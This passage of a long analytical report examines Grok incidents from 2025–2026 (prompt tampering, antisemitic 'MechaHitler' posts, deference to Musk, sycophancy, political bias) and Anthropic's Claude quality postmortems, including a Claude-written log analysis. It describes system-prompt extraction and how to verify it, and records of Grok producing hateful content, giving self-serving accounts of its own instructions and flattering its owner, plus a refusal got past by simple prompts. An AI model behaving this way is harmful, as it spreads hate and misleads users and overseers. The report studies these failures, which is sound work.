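The simplest way to check whether a model has revealed its real prompt is to ask more than once. When OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several different ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. This works because made-up text varies from one attempt to the next. If a model inventing a 60-word instruction had a 90% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each word, the chance of two inventions matching throughout would be 0.9 to the 60th power,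 or about one in 550. If three or four people get identical text in separate conversations, the model is very unlikely to have made it up.

Matching text can still be misleading if the model found it somewhere other than its own prompt. In July 2025 users tried to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the later model Grok 4. Willison noted that it might be running searches that returned the prompt of ordinary Grok 4. Once an alleged prompt is circulating on X, a chatbot that searches X may quote it to users who ask for its prompt.

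The other check is whether the model behaves as the text would lead it to. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, without telling it anything else. It gave the right date, which it could not have learned in training. He could therefore infer that a hidden prompt had supplied the date, without relying on anything the model wrote about itself.

Several pieces of evidence support the February instruction. Users obtained the wording by asking Grok for it, Grok's displayed reasoning referred to such an instruction, and Babuschkin then confirmed it. The May instruction is less certain. The Decoder reports several replies in which Grok claimed it had to treat "white genocide" as real and the song as racially motivated, the same two points as in the answer Fortune reported. This is some evidence of an instruction, but the replies match only in gist, and by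 then the theory had spread widely on X.

### The doubts about the Holocaust's death toll

On 15 May, the day after the South African replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons, though it also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable". Rolling Stone reported the reply, and other outlets did so over the next few days. The Independent noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes "gross minimisation of the number of the victims".

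The next day a user asked Grok why it had been sceptical. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial*, Grok blamed "an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14" that was "corrected by May 15". Another reply mentioned "a rogue employee's action", and a third, which Futurism quotes, defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical".

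This explanation came from Grok, not from xAI. According to The Decoder, xAI had still not clarified by 19 May whether the Holocaust reply was connected to the 14 May change. xAI had already published its statement about South Africa when the user asked, so Grok could have picked up the idea of an unauthorized change from posts and news reports.

The explanation may also be wrong. Newsday dates the fixes to Wednesday, and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. If the unauthorized line had been removed by then, something else was leading Grok to question "mainstream" figures. One candidate is a passage, approved by the company, in the prompt that xAI published that Thursday: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." In *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the German technology site heise judged the published prompts essentially technical and found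 no evidence that they influenced content, but those two sentences are hard to read that way.

The Decoder considered the unauthorized change a possible cause of Grok's behavior, because it had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. Either version of the prompt could have caused the behavior. xAI had both and could have run an ablation in an afternoon to help determine which was responsible. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

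### What "unauthorized modification" left open

xAI's two explanations are similar, but they leave different things unknown.

| Question | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone change the prompt? | Yes, xAI confirmed it | Yes, xAI confirmed it |
| What did the new line say? | Users published the key sentence | xAI gave only a general description |
| Who wrote it? | An unnamed employee from OpenAI, according to Babuschkin | xAI did not say |
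| Why? | The employee thought it would help, according to Babuschkin | xAI did not say |
| How did it get past review? | Accounts differ | Someone "circumvented" the process, according to xAI |

Many news reports said an employee made the May change. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed out that xAI's description of the incident doesn't say so. The company did promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee was responsible, but it named nobody.

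Gizmodo suspected that Musk was behind the change to Grok's prompt. On 13 May he had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road with the comment "So many crosses". Another account had claimed that the crosses stood for murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that they commemorated farmers of any race. The prompt was changed at 3:15 AM California time on 14 May, which was early afternoon in Qatar. Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, so the hour does not rule him out.

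The contradiction gives Musk a motive, but it also gives one to any employee who wanted to please him. Gizmodo conceded this and said it had no proof. xAI called the change "unauthorized," but outsiders couldn't check who had permission to make it. xAI knew the time of the change to within a few minutes, so it presumably had a log that also identified the account used. Publishing that log entry with the name removed, but with the wording of the change left in, would have answered the most important questions.

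The phrase also drew attention away from xAI's own failure. In February one person had been able to change a public product's instructions, which xAI treated as an individual's misjudgement, and three months later it happened again. Even if both employees acted alone, xAI was responsible for how easily they could make these changes.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI promised three things in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, because its automated systems had not caught these.

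xAI kept its first promise at once, at least in part, and Grok's prompts were on GitHub by Thursday 15 May. The collection covers both the chat assistant and Grok's account on X, and was still online about a year later, when SourcePulse listed it as *grok-prompts*. The Verge's report, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major companies it checked that made their prompts public.

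xAI had promised to publish every change to Grok's prompts, but it didn't. When it explained Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, it blamed wording that had never appeared in the published history. Willison called xAI's practice of updating the files by hand "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested publishing new prompts automatically when they go live. In April 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. He didn't explain why he left out xAI, whose files were still available, but he may have discounted them because the July explanation had shown they were incomplete.

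Readers of the published prompt files also have to trust that Grok is running the same text. Several people can test this by independently extracting the prompt from Grok and comparing it with the published one, but extraction can't reveal controls outside the prompt. When someone asked xAI to disclose those as well, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

Nobody outside xAI can inspect its reviews. The unpublished wording in July shows that the public record was incomplete, but not whether anyone at xAI had approved that wording. The monitoring team is just as hard to check. xAI said it was "putting in place" the team, while heise described it as already in place, and Platformer welcomed the plan on the assumption that xAI "actually follows through".

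## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Less than eight weeks after xAI promised tighter control of Grok's prompts, the chatbot's account on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that day. The company later published its most detailed explanation of any Grok fault so far, including the lines it blamed and the ablations it had used to find them. The explanation fits the worst day well, but it leaves out replies from two days earlier. xAI's claim that the language model was not involved is also hard to accept as it stands.

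### From Musk's announcement to the apology

On Friday 4 July Elon Musk wrote on X that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference, which they soon did. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be detrimental, and Fortune (2025) noted that it contrasted their policies with "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for government. On Sunday, when a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, Grok answered "Jewish executives", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, citing NBC News, reports that before the update Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood.

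At about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the software behind Grok's account. On Tuesday its replies became far worse. When a user asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, it named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and added an antisemitic remark about her surname. *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post in which the journalist Kelsey Piper described "Cindy Steinberg" as a troll account with stolen photos, created to make people angry. Another user asked which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white hate". Maginative (2025) reported that Grok chose Hitler and wrote approvingly of camps. Grok also insulted Turkey's president and made offensive comments about Polish politicians.

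xAI disabled the account's replies at about 3:13 PM on Tuesday, some 16 hours after the software change. For a while Grok stayed silent or answered only with pictures. Turkey blocked some of its content, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI's apology came late on Friday night, by which time it was already 12 July in much of the world. The company posted it from Grok's own account, so Maginative had to explain that it appeared to be an official statement and not something the chatbot had generated.

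The posts were easy to trace to Grok because they appeared publicly on X under its name, usually below the question that had prompted them, until xAI deleted them. Mowshowitz warned that a message to Grok can contain instructions that readers can't see, so a reply may have been more engineered than it looks. He also thought the examples were obviously cherry-picked, and noted that Grok still criticised Trump in other replies that week. Nobody published the share of replies that were antisemitic, but this mattered less than it had for GPT-4o's flattery, because xAI could not defend even one post praising Hitler.

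### Compliant users, compliant model

Musk first blamed the way people had used Grok, writing on 9 July that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please (The Decoder, *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*). Some users were trying to provoke it, but the user who asked about the screenshot had requested only a name, and Grok added the remark about the surname unasked. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also found that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

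xAI's statement of 12 July gave a fuller cause. The company wrote that the update on Monday night had affected an "upstream code path", meaning software that handles a request before it reaches the language model. By mistake, the update added a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that xAI no longer meant to use. A copy of the full statement, *groks instructies*, reproduces eleven of them. Several are harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Another told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer to mainstream authority or media, just as the prompt that xAI published in May had done.

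xAI then ran ablations and singled out three of the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

These instructions could plausibly make a hateful thread worse. If the earlier posts are hateful, a hateful reply best matches their tone. The ban on repetition may then have pushed Grok to add something new, and its reply became part of the thread for the next person to ask about. xAI wrote that the instructions had made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had brought to a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

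Musk's explanation was therefore partly right, since Grok had been too compliant. But if xAI's account is correct, the instructions to comply came from its own software. The company's wording still put some of the responsibility on users. xAI attributed the shutdown to "increased abusive usage" and, according to The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025), thanked people on X whose feedback had helped to identify the "abuse".

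### What the ablations show

xAI did not publish the details of its ablations, but the method is simple enough to illustrate. Suppose that its engineers took a thread in which Grok had praised Hitler and ran it 100 times with all eleven instructions, then 100 times with one line deleted. If Grok praised Hitler 30 times in the first set and twice in the second, the deleted line made a large difference on that thread, because nothing else had changed. OpenAI had published no such test for GPT-4o's flattery. After deleting the whole set of instructions, xAI also simulated the threads that had set Grok off and reported that the problem had gone.

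Outsiders can't judge how strong the result was, because xAI did not say how many threads it used, how often it ran each one, what counted as a bad reply, or how much each line contributed. Deleting lines one at a time can also mislead. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, deleting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. xAI wrote that it had run "multiple ablations", so it may also have deleted lines in combination. The wording of the instructions is slightly uncertain too, because xAI quoted an instruction to "follow the tone and context" that does not appear in those words in its own list.

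An ablation of this kind uses the same model throughout, so it cannot show whether the model matters. Testing that would require giving the same instructions and threads to a different model. If that model also praised Hitler 30 times in 100, the instructions alone would be enough to cause the behavior. If it never did, the behavior would depend on both the instructions and something in Grok.

An ablation also cannot explain how the old code became active or why nobody caught it. xAI said it tests each new model by itself and again once it is connected to the Grok account, where the tests include running the system prompt against the kinds of people who use X. But the update on 7 July changed other software, and xAI did not say whether it had gone through the same tests. If it had, the tests missed a fault that users ran into within hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on Tuesday morning but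 let Grok keep replying until mid-afternoon.

### Was the language model involved?

xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This could mean that nobody had changed the model that night, or that the model had contributed nothing to the posts. The evidence for the narrower claim is fairly good. According to xAI, no other service that used its models was affected, and Mowshowitz found that all the reports concerned the public account, not the private Grok chat. Private conversations are less visible, however, so a fault there would have produced fewer reports.

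The broader claim conflicts with what Musk wrote on 12 July, the date on xAI's apology. He complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "mechahitler" and left-wing answers, which he described with an insult. He said he had spent hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, before developers add prompts and other software. xAI's first statement, on 8 July, had also mentioned training, thanking X's users for helping it to "update the model where training could be improved". Musk's remark suggests he thought the model had absorbed material that a prompt could bring out, though it does not prove that the model had changed.

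xAI's account cannot explain Grok's weekend remark about Jewish executives, which came the day before the software update. Edits to Grok's published prompt are an obvious possible cause. By Sunday the prompt included instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. (Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune that the change came on Monday.) eWeek reported that xAI soon deleted the line about political incorrectness.

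Mowshowitz did not believe that this line could have caused the posts about Hitler, and was "very confident" that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced similar posts. He thought fine-tuning was a more likely cause. But he wrote this before xAI published the deprecated instructions, and he was relying on experience rather than a test. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had posted screenshots of Grok's February instruction, pointed to a larger edit two days earlier, which had removed warnings about posts on X and search results. That could matter a great deal because Grok draws its facts from X.

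xAI does not seem to have thought that the published line was to blame either. The repaired prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, with the new condition that they rest on empirical evidence and not on anecdotes, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The New York Times later came closest to an independent test. Its reporters applied system prompts that xAI had published at different dates to Grok through the API, and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. With the May prompt, Grok declined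 to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt, it named the left. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

This is good evidence that the published prompts changed Grok's political answers, but the reporters did not recreate the posts of 8 July. They asked survey questions rather than replying in hostile threads, and the published prompts did not contain the instructions that xAI blamed. Most likely, the weekend's changes tilted Grok's answers, and Monday's instructions then made it match and extend whatever hatred it found on X. If so, xAI's explanation accounts for the worst posts but not the first ones.

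### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4, a new model, late on Wednesday 9 July, the day after the posts about Hitler. Within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the discovery to Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, who asked about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk.

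Willison (2025), in *Grok*, traced the report to another X user, then paid $22.50 for a month's subscription to test it himself. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." On his first attempt, Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for posts from Musk's account about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. Grok answered "Israel". Willison published the prompt, a video and a link to the whole conversation, so readers could inspect the searches and repeat the test.

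Few people had counted how often Grok searched for Musk's views. Willison knew of three runs in which it did, including his own, and one in which it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Even if those four runs had been a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and people were more likely to post the runs that mentioned Musk. Still, a model would rarely restrict a search to Musk's account by chance. TechCrunch got similar searches on other contested subjects, including immigration, but Grok did not look up Musk's views when someone asked which type of mango was best.

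After what had happened in February and May, an instruction in the system prompt was the obvious explanation, but Willison found no mention of Musk when he asked Grok for its prompt and for the instructions to its search tool. He guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had the information that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI. When the question was changed from "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches, none of them reported to be about Musk, and produced a long comparison of both sides. This supports his guess only weakly, because it was a single run.

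xAI soon confirmed most of this. By 13 July it had added a comment to Grok's prompt stating that relying on its developers' public remarks was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July it explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. It added a line telling Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis". An outsider had found nearly the same cause four days earlier, but xAI published no figures to show how often the searches had happened or whether the new line stopped them.

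On the same day, xAI admitted to a related fault that the July scandal had helped to create. Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a popular meme about "MechaHitler". To fix this, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025), and later added "even when asked" to the instruction.

### Praise for Musk, November 2025

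In November users found that Grok's public account would declare Musk the best at almost anything. *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that it rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* gave several examples, including one in which Grok judged him a better communist than Joseph Stalin. These comparisons were clearly absurd even without a base rate, and many of the posts soon disappeared.

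On 20 November Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", which means wording questions to get a model to say what its makers don't want. This was much like his explanation in July, but the evidence for it was weaker. The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the questions were open-ended, and Engadget noted that he had not explained what was adversarial about them. Asking Grok the same questions about another billionaire would have been a simple way to test whether it praised anyone a user named, which would be ordinary sycophancy, or only Musk, which would mean the cause had something to do with him.

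The praise may be explained by a new model, Grok 4.1, which xAI had released a few days before. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* cites a headline about that model's greater tendency to sycophancy. But Musk acknowledged that the praise was absurd without naming any change to the model or its prompt, and no postmortem like the one in July followed.

### Which way Grok leans

Complaints about Grok's politics came from both sides. On 4 November 2025, an election day, conservative users complained that Grok had recommended voting for Democrats when they showed it sample ballots. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, reported that other users had got the same result in Virginia, and its writer got a similar one with part of a California ballot. *AI's Political Architecture*, from Free Systems, reports that political scientists had already asked Americans to judge how the main models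 released by late summer 2025 answered contentious questions, and that the Americans rated Grok the most left-wing.

After the July 2025 repair, Grok's prompt allowed it to ignore users who demanded a set format or a partisan reply to a subjective political question. But by March 2026, Musk and xAI were advertising one-sided answers as a strength. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes screenshots in which Grok 4.20 answered political questions with yes or no while some of its rivals hedged. If a developer promotes an answer, a screenshot of it isn't evidence that the system departed from what the developer wanted.

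Later that year The Washington Post asked several models political questions and requested 30-word answers. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33%, and both in 27%. Mediaite called this one of the most balanced results, but the balance was across all the answers, and nearly three-quarters of them gave only one side.

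In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. The prompt demanded one name and forbade hedging. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026):

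| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All races | Republican in 92% of answers | Democrat in 97% of answers |
| Districts that strongly favour the other party | Republican in 47 of 72 | Democrat in 57 of 67 |
| 30 races without web search | Refused 27, chose a Democrat in 3 | Chose a Democrat in 24 and a Republican in 1, refused 5 |

Outsiders can test a model with web search turned off, and doing so changed Grok's behaviour almost completely. Its choice of Republicans evidently depended on what it found online. It drew on a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and on the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT-6.1 Sol mostly chose Democrats even without searching, so Parikh concluded that its preference came largely from the model itself.

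The test does not show why Grok found those sources. Its training may have taught it to search in a certain way, or the search tool may favour certain sites. The researchers also found that a request to Grok through the API carried about 1,240 extra tokens that they could not see. These may contain political instructions or only routine ones, and outsiders can't remove them to test their effect. Musk's company, which Bot Mutiny calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to TechCrunch in time for its report on the study.

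OpenAI objected that a forced choice through the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps did refuse the question at first, but Parikh said simple prompts got past the refusals and produced similar recommendations.

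## Reports that Claude had got worse, 2025 and 2026

Users of Anthropic's Claude complained in August 2025, and again from March 2026, that it had got worse. Both times Anthropic investigated, found three separate faults, published a postmortem and insisted that it had not weakened Claude on purpose. ChatGPT users had made similar complaints in 2023, and OpenAI had denied them. By 2026 some Claude users had much better evidence than those ChatGPT users, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had kept logs of their sessions on their own computers.

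### Three faults in August 2025

Users began reporting poor answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first Anthropic could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints, and it began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. On 9 September it posted a notice on its status page acknowledging two faults. Willison (2025) reproduced the notice in *Anthropic status*. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, added a third fault and gave a technical explanation.

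One fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up servers for a planned version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which shares requests out among servers, sent many more there. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic didn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

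Another fault, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's TPUs (AI chips designed by Google), occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The last fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before picking each token, the software ranks the most likely candidates. Some steps of that calculation stored numbers in 16 bits and others in 32, which is more precise. The steps could therefore give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. In a simplified example, one step calculates the top token's probability as 0.3015 and sets that as the minimum for keeping a token. The next step has the same probability rounded to 16 bits, 0.3008, so it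 discards the token.

In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed tokens disappearing when the temperature was zero and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the rounding problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the top candidates, and with certain batch sizes and model configurations that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

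| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

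### Why users contradicted one another

At the end of August, one person could get bad responses from Sonnet 4 all afternoon while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. The colleague might have been using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, or through Google's, where it never affected as much as 0.0004%. An Opus 4.1 user might have seen stray Thai characters on 26 August and none a few days later.

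The misrouting affected users very unevenly, even when they used the same model on the same service, because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it usually answered the follow-up requests too. In 100 conversations of 50 requests each, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would send 40 requests to the wrong server. If those 40 were scattered at random, about 33 conversations would contain at least one, and hardly anyone would notice. If the routing were perfectly sticky, all 40 could fall in a single conversation, and that user would report that Claude had become useless while the other 99 saw no problem.

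The status page had described the misrouting as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem reported that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Both can be true because the first figure counts requests and the second counts people, but the first gave complainants a poor idea of how many others had the same problem. The status page also listed the incident as resolved a week before the fix reached every server.

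### What hid the faults from Anthropic

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss the fault. The evaluations were also noisy. On a test of 500 tasks with a pass rate of 70%, chance alone typically moves the score by about two points. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower it by less than one point even if every misrouted request failed. A test that doesn't go through the live servers can't detect faulty routing. Anthropic later promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

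Anthropic's privacy rules made these complaints harder to investigate. The rules limit when its engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly those that people have not sent in as feedback. This protects users, but it meant that engineers often could not examine the exchange behind a complaint on Reddit or X.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two. Users helped with the later diagnosis. After withdrawing the faulty sampling code from Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed user reports of problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and it withdrew the code there as well. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but it removed the code from that model too, as a precaution.

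Anthropic gave better evidence of a root cause than most developers have. It published dates and rates, and for the compiler fault it showed a short piece of code that produced wrong results on a TPU and correct ones on an ordinary processor. Its evidence of how much each fault lowered the quality of the answers is weaker, because it published no scores comparing answers with and without the fault.

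### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is software that lets Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. In early March 2026, its users began to complain about careless work. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts across X, GitHub and Reddit to work out what had changed. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all in the software around the model.

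On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The company explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

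On 26 March Anthropic released an update meant to save time and money when someone returned to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can use its earlier reasons for making an edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which is cheaper than processing it again, but the cache expires when a session is idle. The update was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Because of a bug, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

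The deletions also kept changing the conversation history, so the cached copy no longer matched it. Anthropic believes this is why some people hit their usage limits unexpectedly fast, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

The last change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt, as xAI had done after Grok's antisemitic posts, but with a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

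Anthropic did not state how many evaluations it had run. If it ran many, one could show a 3% drop by chance, though finding the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. No individual user could have proved a drop of that size. Someone whose tasks succeed 60% of the time would need more than 4,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 57%, and the limits lasted four days.

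The reasoning bug was much more serious, yet it passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce, as did a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) concluded that staff had not been using the same builds as the public. Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the exact public version.

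### Who wrote the AMD analysis

The account stellaraccident posted the best-known user report of the episode on 2 April in Claude Code's public issue tracker on GitHub. The report had more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the account's owner as Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, because she had linked to the account on LinkedIn three weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, wrote more cautiously that the report "appears to be" hers.

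Laurenzo filed the issue and vouched for it, adding that every senior engineer on her team had "reported similar experiences/anecdotes" (quoted in TechRadar). But she doesn't seem to have done the analysis the press credited to her. The full text is also on the GitHub account of another engineer, Ben Vanik, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which he introduces as "Produced by claude based on my extensive data". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, who linked to a script on the same account, also claimed to be the author. The text ends with a note from Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the report as written by the model from its own session logs and includes the line "Please give me back my ability to think."

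Claude had therefore analysed the evidence of its own alleged carelessness. Its account of itself is no more reliable than Grok's accounts of its instructions in May 2025, and according to the note, the model cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. The counts can be checked, however, because the logs list every file that Claude read or edited, and anyone who has them can count again.

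### What the session logs showed

The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four of Vanik's projects, dated 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it, and the figure people quoted most was the number of files Claude read per edit. It fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March.

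Edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% of all edits to 33.7%. Vanik interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the early period and 5.9 times in the later one.

The weekly figures are more revealing when they stand beside the changes that Anthropic made:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
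| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, with Opus 4.6 (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort (3 or 4 March); began hiding reasoning (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | All reasoning hidden (12 March) |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning bug (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

More than four-fifths of the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes described in Anthropic's postmortem and before Anthropic began to hide Claude's reasoning from users. The analysis nevertheless opens by asserting that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality.

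The logs have serious limits as evidence. They come from one person, whose working habits were changing fast. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March he moved to ten projects and often ran more than ten sessions at once. New projects and less supervision could lower the number of files read per edit even if the model had not changed. The early sample is also small, since the percentages imply about 1,160 edits before 13 February, against nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Opus 4.6 arrived during the early period, so some of the good work presumably came from an older model. Most of his January logs were also missing. Vanik blames Claude for deleting them, and he warned others that Claude Code erases old logs by default.

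Some of the dramatic figures are unreliable. A script that Vanik had written to catch Claude giving up early or disowning its errors fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he had written it in response to that behaviour, so it may not have fired earlier simply because it didn't exist yet. The daily counts in the text add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149, not 173. The text also reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. But its own percentages imply some 16,000 tool calls by 12 February. A request can contain several tool calls but is unlikely to average ten or more, so the February count is probably incomplete.

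These errors do not affect the main trend, which is based on tens of thousands of reads and edits. But they suggest that nobody checked the model's arithmetic before the report reached thousands of readers.

### Cherny's reply

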